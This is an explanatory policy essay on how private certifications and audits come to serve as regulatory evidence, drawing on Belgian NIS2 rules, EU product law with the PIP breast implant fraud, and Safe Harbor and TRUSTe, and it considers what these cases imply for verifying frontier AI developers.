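# How private certifications become de facto regulatory evidence, and the risks for frontier AI

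## What a certificate is and how it gains legal weight

In private certification, an organisation outside government examines a company, product or process and states in writing that it meets a published standard. Companies buy certification mainly to reassure customers. In many fields, public authorities also accept a private certificate or audit as evidence that a company is obeying the law, sometimes because a statute requires it and sometimes because they have too few inspectors to check for themselves. Lawmakers are now considering or adopting similar arrangements for the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

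Belgian cybersecurity law shows how a private certificate gains legal weight. The law implements NIS2, an EU directive on the security of computer networks in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. *FAQ NIS2*, published by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), the authority in charge, explains the process. An electricity company that the law classes as an "essential entity", for example, must undergo a regular conformity assessment. It can ask state inspectors to do this, or hire a certification body to assess it against either ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or CyFun, a Belgian framework. If it chooses ISO/IEC 27001, the certification body's auditors examine the company and issue a certificate. The authorities then presume, "until proven otherwise", that the company meets its cybersecurity obligations, even if no state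 inspector has visited.

The presumption applies only if the certificate covers all of the company's networks and systems and comes from a certification body authorised by the CCB. A certificate for a single data centre is not enough, nor is a parent company's certificate enough for its subsidiary. Inspectors may still visit a certified company at any time, and fines for an essential entity run up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that follows some other standard gets no presumption and has to show the inspectors that it has taken every required measure. A company that opts for state inspection does not seem to get the presumption either, because the CCB leaves the assessments that lead to it entirely to the certification bodies.

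It is too early to know how well this works. CADE's *Belgian cybersecurity authority outlines NIS2 assessment requirements for essential entities*, an update from a civil-society project on digital policy, gives 18 April 2027 as the deadline for the assessments. If a company falls short by then, the CCB may ask it for a plan to reach the full level a year later.

### Standards, certificates and attestation reports

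People use "certified" loosely for several kinds of work done by different organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not certify anyone, and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. It defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certification body itself works according to international standards. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that certifiers are largely private, issue certificates under their own names and bear responsibility for them. Accreditation is optional unless a law or contract requires it, as the Belgian rules do. An audit is the examination itself, which may result in a certificate, a signed opinion, a list of faults or nothing that anyone outside the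 company sees.

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor examines a company's management system for information security. The company has to assess its risks, choose security measures, train its staff, monitor its systems and correct what goes wrong. According to ISO, the 2022 edition lists 93 controls in four groups (organisational, people, physical and technological). *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, a page from the accredited certifier NSF, describes a three-year cycle with an audit each year. A competent auditor should notice if a company has no procedure for cancelling the passwords of departed staff. But the audit does not establish that a capable attacker would fail, and it does not cover systems outside the agreed scope or changes the company makes after the visit.

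SOC 2, the usual American instrument, works differently. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and a licensed accounting firm examines a company that provides services to others, such as a payroll or cloud-storage firm. The result, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, is an examination report and not a certificate. This reference calls such documents attestation reports. A table in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) breaks down the fuller version, known as type 2. It contains:

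- management's own description of the system;
- management's written assertion that the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout a stated period;
- the auditor's opinion on both, with a description of the tests and their results.

The controls have to give "reasonable assurance", not certainty, that the company kept its commitments to customers and met its system requirements. A company that promises less therefore has less to live up to, within the limits the criteria set. The examination generally covers a particular system, not the whole company. Management may also use the "carve-out method", which leaves suppliers' controls out of the description, so a report on a payroll service can omit the controls at the data centre that hosts it.

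The two instruments also differ in what an outsider can learn. Anyone can look up an accredited ISO certificate in an online database, but the entry confirms the certificate's status and gives little idea of what the auditors found. A SOC 2 report details the findings, but only people who already know the system well enough to interpret the report may read it. These readers can include regulators with that knowledge, but generally not journalists or ordinary citizens.

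Both instruments are only as reliable as the auditor's work. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recounts an anonymous whistleblower's claims against Delve, whose platform helps companies prepare for SOC 2. The whistleblower alleges that audit conclusions were written before the observation periods had ended, and that controls were marked effective even though evidence for access reviews or incident-response tests was missing. Delve denies this, saying that it issues no compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. If the whistleblower is right, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports with no real testing behind them, and customers would have struggled to tell those reports from honest ones.

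Even an honest auditor can only apply the existing criteria. The CCB states that the top level of CyFun can mitigate 100% of attacks, the middle level 94% and the basic level 82%. It validated the framework with profiles of attacks that had already succeeded, so the figures are much less informative about new methods than about known ones. Criteria also age. The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, with revised guidance from 2022. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027.

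### Six kinds of legal weight

Legal systems attach very different consequences to these documents, and the clearest way to compare them is by who has to prove what. The table runs roughly from the strongest effect to the weakest, though a generously drafted safe harbour can protect a company better than a narrow presumption.

| Legal effect | What the company must show | What the authority or claimant must show |
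|---|---|---|
| Condition for market access | That it holds the certificate; without one it may not sell, however safe the product | That a certified product is dangerous or unlawful after all |
| Presumption of conformity | That it follows the recognised standard or holds the recognised certificate | That it is breaking the law all the same |
| Safe harbour | That it meets the condition in the statute | That it does not meet the condition; proof of harm alone is not enough |
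| Rebuttable presumption in court | That it has the finding to which the law attaches the presumption | That the presumed fact, for example reasonable care, is untrue |
| Factor in setting fines | That it held the certificate and deserves credit for it | The violation itself; the authority then decides how much the certificate counts |
| Unwritten supervisory reliance | Nothing in law; in practice it hands over the report | Whatever it had to show before, if it looks at all |

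EU product law uses the first two. For some products, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a member state has designated for the task. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard listed in the EU's Official Journal) has a presumption of conformity. The Belgian scheme also belongs in the second row. Its certificate shifts the burden of proof, but an inspector who finds unprotected servers can still act.

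The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives businesses a safe harbour against civil claims over data breaches. A business can defend itself by proving that it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as the ISO 27000 family. The scale of the programme must suit the business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. If the business proves this, it has a defence to the claim that poor security caused the breach, and the claimant cannot overcome that defence merely by arguing that a careful company would have done more. The statute does not require a certificate, but a certificate would presumably be among the most convenient pieces of evidence, so a private finding can gain legal weight even though the law does not mention it.

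When a final revision of a framework listed in Ohio's statute is published, businesses have one year to conform to it or they lose the defence. The Belgian decree goes further and names no edition of ISO/IEC 27001, so the newest always applies. In both places, a private committee can change what the law in effect requires without a vote by legislators.

A rebuttable presumption in court is weaker than the Ohio defence because the claimant can still win by proving that the company was careless. In fining decisions, the certificate matters only after the authority has established a violation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, approved certification is one of the factors that authorities weigh when they set a fine.

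Reliance on certification is hardest to observe when it is unwritten. ISO notes that companies often seek ISO/IEC 27001 certification, which is voluntary, to assure regulators and others. An official with forty companies to supervise and time to inspect five will probably skip those with clean reports. No rule requires this, and the decision leaves little trace. Private findings used this way are de facto regulatory evidence because authorities treat them as showing compliance although no law makes them conclusive. Officials can also spread reliance on certification through advice. The CCB recommends that companies under NIS2 require certification in their supplier contracts, and many of those suppliers will be firms that the law itself does not cover.

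### Why authorities rely on private findings

The standard scholarly account is the regulator-intermediary-target model, which Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) set out in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*. They place a third party between the rule-maker and the rule-taker, objecting to the usual picture of regulation as a relationship between those two alone. The regulator makes the rules, the target has to follow them, and the intermediary works with the regulator, formally or informally, to influence the target. In the Belgian case, the CCB is the regulator, the certification body is the intermediary, and the electricity company is the target.

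Regulators use intermediaries for assets they lack themselves, which the article groups under operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy. The plainest reason is cost. The US Food and Drug Administration has a limited number of inspectors for food imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors. Using certification firms is also faster, because they usually exist already and an agency would need years to recruit and train the same staff. Private certifiers can also work across borders more easily than officials can. Belgium accepts ISO/IEC 27001 certificates from certification bodies that foreign accreditors have approved under an international recognition agreement, provided that the CCB has also authorised them.

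The same model helps locate failures. Abbott and his co-authors use "capture" to mean that one party dominates another, and they describe several ways it happens. An intermediary has a reason to be lenient when the target pays it and can switch to a competitor. Intermediaries can also influence the regulator. Inspection firms, for example, press for rules that an auditor can check on paper, because field audits cost more and are harder to do consistently. A regulator may also appoint an intermediary mainly to appear to be acting. They cite the 2012 factory fire in Karachi, which happened shortly after accredited private auditors had certified the building's operator.

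Accreditation is supposed to guard against this, but it adds another intermediary that somebody has to check. Reputation, professional norms and compulsory rotation of auditors may also help. The model is useful for deciding where to look, but it includes no estimate of how often any of these safeguards work. That requires evidence from particular industries.

### Why claims about frontier models are hard to check

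A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers make claims about these models that matter to everyone, such as that a model will not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer holds most of the evidence, including the model's internal parameters, the training records and the results of unpublished tests. Outsiders can question a released model, but they need the company's permission to examine it in depth, and a test may find no dangerous behaviour because it was the wrong test. The CCB could validate its criteria against past cyberattacks, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes to use in the same way.

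Audits before release may not fully capture how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings, according to a warning cited in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy. NTIA thought voluntary certification could help buyers if it were rigorous and independent enough, but considered mandatory certification impractical for AI systems in general. Some commenters, including OpenAI, supported government licensing for the most powerful models, while others objected that licences would protect large established companies from new competitors.

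Who does the checking seems to matter a good deal. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and sketched several options for AI. They rated a government-enforced regime, with state inspections and independent government attempts to break in, "high" on the security it would achieve. They rated an industry-led certification scheme with third-party auditors "medium-low", mainly because a voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements mild enough for companies to join. The industry scheme did much better on the burden it would place on companies. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, informed by case studies and interviews. They cover the protection of models against theft, misuse and compromise, which a developer could do very well while knowing rather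 little about what its model might do.

US state laws and federal bills include the idea of independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license or approve to assess AI developers. Private certification has already begun without them. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners say it addresses business risk, so a favourable finding would give an official little evidence about the risk of mass death.

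## European product safety law and the PIP breast implants

European product law has relied on presumptions like the Belgian one since the 1980s. Before then, the European Community tried to write technical specifications into its directives, but all member states had to agree on them, and negotiations over a single type of product could take years. In May 1985 the Council, where national ministers meet, adopted a resolution on a "New Approach". The legal case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains that directives now set only the essential requirements that a product must meet in the public interest, while private standards bodies, which bring together experts and business representatives, define the technical details. The standards remain voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows them gets the presumption of conformity.

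Two later laws turned this into a general system. Decision 768/2008 is a template for product legislation. It gives lawmakers a set of assessment procedures to choose from, ranging from checks by the manufacturer alone to full examination by a notified body, and it lists conditions for notified bodies, such as independence from the companies they assess. Regulation 1025/2012 covers the standards. The Commission sends a request to one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), checks the finished standard against the request and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Publication creates the presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard it considers inadequate, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference. The EU's AI Act uses the same mechanism for high-risk systems.

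### How a voluntary standard becomes the usual proof

Under the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, a toy and the chemicals in it must not endanger anyone when children use the toy as intended or in another foreseeable way. The directive does not specify how much of each chemical a children's chemistry set may contain. EN 71-4, a standard written by a CEN committee, sets those maximum amounts and prescribes warnings and instructions.

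The company buys a copy of the standard, designs the set to match, tests it and puts the results in a technical file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and prints the CE mark on the box. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the company has followed them, no outside body has to look at the set before it goes on sale. An inspector can still test it later and order it off the shelves, but has to show what is wrong with it.

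A competitor might want to include a substance that EN 71-4 leaves out, in a container that a child cannot open. That is lawful if the set is safe. But the competitor must submit a sample and its documentation to a notified body, pay for the examination and produce its own evidence that the container works. It then gets the same CE mark as the first company, so most manufacturers would need a strong commercial reason to do this. The Court of Justice of the European Union acknowledged in *Public.Resource.Org en Right to Know v Commissie* (2024) that the extra cost and administrative trouble can make any route other than the standard difficult or even impossible.

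For riskier products, such as implants, a notified body takes part in the assessment whether or not the manufacturer follows a standard. Using a standard still saves the manufacturer and the notified body effort, because it gives them an agreed text to work from.

### Are the standards law, and who may read them?

When a private committee's document has this much influence, it matters whether courts can interpret it. That question reached the EU's highest court in a dispute over building material. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*, a builder in Ireland used under-floor material in 2005 that made the building crack, spent €1.6 million on repairs and sued the quarry company that had supplied the material. A harmonised standard covered the material. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court, among other things, whether Irish judges had to use the standard's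 test methods to decide if the supplier had broken the contract.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard at issue, because such standards form part of EU law once the Official Journal has listed them. Private experts write them, but the Commission requests and supervises the work, and the legal effects begin only with publication. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges in a contract dispute. They could consider other evidence, and the presumption that the material was fit for use did not settle whether it was of acceptable quality under Irish sales law. The presumption therefore protects a manufacturer mainly against public authorities that want to keep its product off the market, and a dissatisfied customer can still win a contract claim.

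Lawyers disagree about how far the first part of the ruling goes. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads it narrowly, as being only about which questions national courts may refer to the Court of Justice. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expects it to involve European judges more in technical standardisation. The narrow reading became harder to defend in March 2024, when the Court used the same principle to decide who may see the standards.

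That dispute began in 2018, when two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that support EU rules on toys and chemicals, including the standard for chemistry sets (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, partly because people may need to read a standard to check whether a product obeys the law.

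The Court did not abolish copyright in standards, and CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024), the standards bodies' response, stresses that this protection was "not in question". The case also concerned only the standards. Someone who reads EN 71-4 can now find out what a manufacturer should have done, but the ruling gives no access to the technical file or a notified body's audit report, which would show what the manufacturer did.

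### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, in 1991. PIP needed a notified body because, unlike a toy company, it could not declare its own products safe. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, gives the dates of PIP's certifications. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When breast implants moved into class III, the EU's highest risk class for medical devices, PIP also had to submit the design of its silicone implant. It did so on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate 19 days later, on 15 March.

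The design file specified a gel from the company Nusil, but by then PIP had already been using a different silicone for more than a year. French criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002. PIP presumably switched to save money, since the industrial-grade gel was seven times cheaper than medical-grade silicone, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*.

TÜV examined PIP's procedures and paperwork, including the design file, batch records and production instructions, but never tested an implant. TÜV Rheinland says in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that EU law required it to certify the quality management system and that PIP hid every sign of the undeclared gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* counts 13 TÜV visits between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach.

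PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they learned that an audit was coming, and they deleted purchases of it from the company's database. But they did not falsify the records for the approved gel, made by Nusil. Those records showed that purchases fell steeply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department repeatedly from November 2004. If they had compared the recorded gel purchases with the number of implants made, they would have seen that the figures could not both be right.

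TÜV argued in court that this comparison is harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of raw materials, separate one type of implant from PIP's other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV said nobody would do this at every audit without already suspecting something. That is a fair point about routine audits, but it is less persuasive for a year with no purchases at all.

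### How the fraud came out

State inspectors discovered the fraud. According to *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013), a report by the French medicines agency ANSM, a surgeon helped raise the alarm by sending in reports about the implants. Other incident reports were also increasing, and PIP did not give the agency a satisfactory explanation. The agency's inspectors went to the factory in mid-March 2010. *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, a review of the authorities' own supervision of PIP, dates the decision to suspend sales to 29 March. PIP went into liquidation the next day. In 2013 a criminal court in Marseille convicted Mas and four other executives of fraud and sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

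The authorities had earlier reasons to watch PIP closely. France suspended PIP's silicone implants in December 2000 and lifted the suspension four months later, after examining documents that PIP had supplied. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances, le rapport PIP dévoile ses recommandations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve PIP's implants in 2000, and that the French agency failed to take this into account. Neither decision could have caught the gel fraud, which started later. The same article reports the official view that even an unannounced inspection might have missed such an elaborate deception. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence thought instead that a surprise visit by TÜV would inevitably have exposed the gel, given how the employees concealed it.

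PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010. About 30,000 women in France received them, and by 2018 more than 18,000 had had them removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The often-quoted figure of 400,000 women worldwide is a rough estimate from a lawyer for the victims. Many removals were precautionary. By the end of 2012, ANSM (2013) had counted 4,061 women in France who had implants removed after a rupture or another adverse event, and 2,703 who reported a rupture. A 2012 British report, cited in DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), found that PIP implants ruptured about twice as often as others.

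The incident reports that reached the authorities gave a much weaker warning. TÜV told the French courts that the authorities' own review put reported ruptures from 2002 to 2007 at around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers, and that an increase appeared only at the end of 2009. If that is right, the incident statistics took about seven years to show the problem, while the purchase records showed it by 2004.

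### What a notified body owes to patients

PIP had no money left to pay its victims, so many of them sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical devices directive required.

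According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case involving breast implants* (2017), a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. If there is evidence that a device may break the rules, however, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also said that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of medical devices. But *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) notes that the Court left national courts to decide whether a patient can claim damages when a body fails in its duties.

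The duty is somewhat circular, because a notified body must examine the business records when it has evidence of a problem, and at PIP the best evidence was in those records. The French courts found a way around this. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the Cour de cassation ruled against TÜV in October 2018 because the auditors had said that they checked the raw-material records, and so should have investigated further. The argument is convincing on these facts, but it implies that an auditor who never asks for the records may be safer from a lawsuit than one who reads them carelessly.

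The Aix-en-Provence appeal court held TÜV liable in February 2021. It admitted claims from 13,456 women and turned away 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Three months later, a Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable, though only for a limited period, and set provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000 per woman (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

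In May 2023, the Cour de cassation partly reversed the Aix ruling. It upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties of control and vigilance, but sent the question of damages to Lyon for a new hearing. The Aix judges had made TÜV pay for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the judges themselves had found that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites two 2024 rulings in which the Cour de cassation went further, holding that a certifier can be liable for failing to make an unannounced inspection that the circumstances called for.

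Some women have received more than provisional sums. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that awards to 13 women averaged €16,555.

By contrast, German courts dismissed claims against TÜV in more than 240 decisions, by the company's count, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also found for it. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV also points out that French criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud, but a company can be deceived and still be negligent. The split between countries matters more, because a certificate from one notified body opened the whole EU market to PIP, while a woman's chance of compensation from that body depended on which country's courts heard her case.

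### The case for the system, and the reforms

Defenders of the system mainly argue that it is fast and that it takes no power away from the state. A manufacturer needs only one certificate for the whole EU and does not have to wait for a central agency to review every device, so patients get good devices sooner. National authorities can still enter a factory, test products and ban them, as the French agency did in the PIP case.

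The second argument is legally correct, but it assumes that authorities will use their powers on certified companies. In France they did so only after complaints had built up, more than seven years into the fraud. The official review recommended more inspectors and more unannounced visits, which suggests the agency had too few of both.

The EU's main response was the Medical Devices Regulation, which it adopted in 2017 and which has applied since May 2021. Several provisions look like direct answers to PIP:

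- Notified bodies must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.
- During an unannounced visit they must test a sample of devices from production.
- For class III devices they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices.

A competent auditor who made the last of these checks in late 2004 would have found the missing gel. The regulation also limits how long the same lead auditor can work on one manufacturer. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again, and experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in assessing them.

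The drawbacks of this are easier to see than the benefits. Notified bodies took a long time to qualify, and the new reviews were slower. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the regulation, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, because it feared hospitals would run short of them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

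It is much less certain whether patients are safer. Frauds as large as PIP's are rare, so a few years without one would prove little, and the extensions have kept many devices on the market under certificates from the old directive. Manufacturers also still choose and pay their notified body, as they did before the regulation. Researchers have tested this kind of arrangement in an experiment with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

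## Data protection: from privacy seals to GDPR certificates

PIP had to let outside auditors into its factory. Between 2000 and 2015, an American company could get a comparable benefit under EU data protection law without an outside audit, by sending a self-certification letter to the US Department of Commerce. EU law now also provides for certificates from accredited bodies, but it gives them less legal weight than that letter had.

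### How Safe Harbor worked

A 1995 EU directive generally let companies send personal data abroad only if the receiving country ensured an "adequate" level of protection. American privacy law differed too much from European law for the whole country to qualify, so the Department of Commerce published privacy principles that individual companies could adopt, such as telling people why a company collects their data and letting them object to its disclosure. In July 2000 the European Commission decided that companies that adopted these principles, known as the Safe Harbor principles, offered adequate protection. Despite its name, Safe Harbor worked as a presumption, the word the principles themselves use.

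The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) reproduces the rules for joining Safe Harbour. A corporate officer signed a letter to the US Department of Commerce describing the company's use of European data and its privacy policy. The letter also had to state whether the company checked its own compliance or used a third party, and which independent body would hear complaints. The benefits began on the day the company notified the department, and the company had to renew every year.

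Private seal companies such as TRUSTe reviewed websites' privacy practices for a fee and let the owners display a badge. Under Safe Harbor, the same company could both verify a client's compliance and handle complaints against that client.

A European data protection authority that distrusted a certified company had limited power to act. It could suspend data transfers to the company if a US agency or the company's independent complaints body had already found a violation. Otherwise it needed a substantial likelihood of a violation, reason to believe that the American enforcers would not deal with it in time, and an imminent risk of grave harm to the people concerned. It also had to make reasonable efforts to warn the company first. The European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013) reports no known case of an authority using this power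 in thirteen years.

By then Safe Harbor had 3,246 members, up from 400 in 2004. The Department of Commerce had become somewhat stricter, keeping 12% of first-time applicants off the list in 2013, up from 6% in 2010. But it mostly read privacy policies and did not fully examine what companies did with the data. It does not seem to have removed any company because its checks had uncovered a compliance problem. About 10% of the companies that claimed to be members had never joined or had let their registration lapse.

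The complaints system had little visible effect. Three of the 881 requests TRUSTe received in 2010 led to a company having to change its privacy policy and website, as did one of 879 in 2011. The Department of Commerce explained that most requests had nothing to do with privacy, such as those from people who had forgotten a password. That is plausible, but no private complaints body had ever referred a company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency responsible for punishing most violations. European authorities also sent the FTC no complaints for the first ten years.

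The safeguards therefore depended on each other, probably more than anyone intended. European authorities needed an American finding or strong evidence of their own to act. The FTC had promised to prioritise referrals, but the bodies closest to the companies made none. The FTC eventually began looking for Safe Harbor violations in every privacy investigation, and brought ten cases from 2009 onwards.

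The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), an American think tank, defended the scheme, arguing that private bodies such as TRUSTe resolved many concerns without legal action. Company executives told its researchers that they took compliance seriously because of the threat of FTC enforcement and damage to their reputation. The executives had an obvious interest in saying so, although it may be true of large, well-known companies. It is less convincing for the 60% of members with 250 employees or fewer, which had less reason to expect the FTC's attention.

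### TRUSTe's skipped reviews

TRUSTe was one of the three main complaints bodies in Safe Harbor, alongside the Better Business Bureaus and a panel of European authorities. It started in 1997 as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in July 2008. Besides its general website seal, it sold seals for children's privacy and, from 2002, for Safe Harbor. It advertised that regulators around the world recognised its seal as a sign of good privacy practice.

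TRUSTe's published rules required every client to be recertified each year, to catch changes made after the first review, such as new tracking of visitors, a new owner or a business model that had come to depend on advertising. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), alleges that TRUSTe skipped the annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleges that the company kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still called TRUSTe a non-profit, in some cases until autumn 2013.

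TRUSTe agreed to settle in November 2014. According to the FTC, it had to pay $200,000 and keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. The order, which the FTC made final after public comment (FTC, 2015), also forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

According to the press report *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company said in its defence that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and involved clients with multiyear contracts. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, wrote that 90% of these clients had two-year contracts and so were reviewed every other year. If these figures are right, TRUSTe carried out more than 9,000 reviews on schedule over the same period, so the lapse was serious but does not suggest that the programme was a sham. The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed companies had misused anyone's data, or say in its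 complaint how many of the missed reviews were for Safe Harbor seals.

An outsider had almost no way to notice a missed annual review. Clicking on a seal opened a TRUSTe page with the holder's name, its seals and their validity dates, none of which would have revealed the lapse. A European authority would have had to ask TRUSTe whether a Safe Harbor member had been through its annual review.

### Were sites with a seal more trustworthy?

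A certifier can follow its own procedures and still approve the wrong companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether websites with a privacy seal deserved more trust than websites without one. He worried about adverse selection, where an easily obtained certificate mainly attracts sites that need it to look respectable. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

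He took about half a million of the most visited websites, using traffic data from a large American internet provider. He then matched them with the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, the Better Business Bureaus' seal programme. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

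| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. These checks address the possibility that TRUSTe's clients ran more complicated sites, which can fail more tests.

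The result for BBBOnLine is much less certain. Edelman credits its stricter checks on applicants, but the better score depends on three bad sites and is not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate favoured sites without the seal, though this was not significant either. If strict checking did make the seal better, it did not attract many customers. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, though it also had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

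Edelman found that TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members did in January 2006. (The 3.4% is lower than the figure in the table, presumably because it includes less popular sites.) He had only recent test results, so he had to assume that sites that behaved badly in 2006 had always done so.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims may be true, but they don't address the study's comparison, because a certification process can improve every site that applies and still attract worse sites than those that don't apply.

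A better objection is that the study measured something TRUSTe had not promised. SiteAdvisor tested how many emails a site sent and whether it offered adware, but TRUSTe's website seal restricted neither. Edelman, who discloses that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that consumers treated the seal as a general sign of good business practice. So the results are good evidence that the seal misled consumers about a site's general conduct, but weaker evidence about compliance with privacy rules.

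On privacy itself, Edelman cites TRUSTe's 2004 investigation of Gratis Internet, which followed complaints from users and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy. Edelman also notes that TRUSTe had reported revoking only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site.

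### Why the Court struck Safe Harbor down

The scheme continued despite all this. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked the Irish data protection commissioner to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate because he saw no evidence that American intelligence had accessed Schrems's data, and considered himself bound by the European Commission's decision that Safe Harbor gave adequate protection. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

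The Court ruled in October 2015, in the case now usually called Schrems I. According to its *Press Release No 117/15* (2015), a national authority must be able to examine such a complaint even if the Commission has already found protection adequate. However, only the Court of Justice can declare the Commission's decision invalid, which it did in this case.

The main problem was that the principles bound only the companies that signed up to them, so even an honest certification by Facebook could not protect Europeans' data from surveillance by American public authorities. A company also had to disregard the principles whenever they conflicted with US national security law. The Commission's decision contained no finding that American law limited this surveillance or gave Europeans an effective legal remedy. Neither the FTC nor the private complaints bodies could provide these protections, because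 they dealt with companies' conduct and had no power over intelligence agencies.

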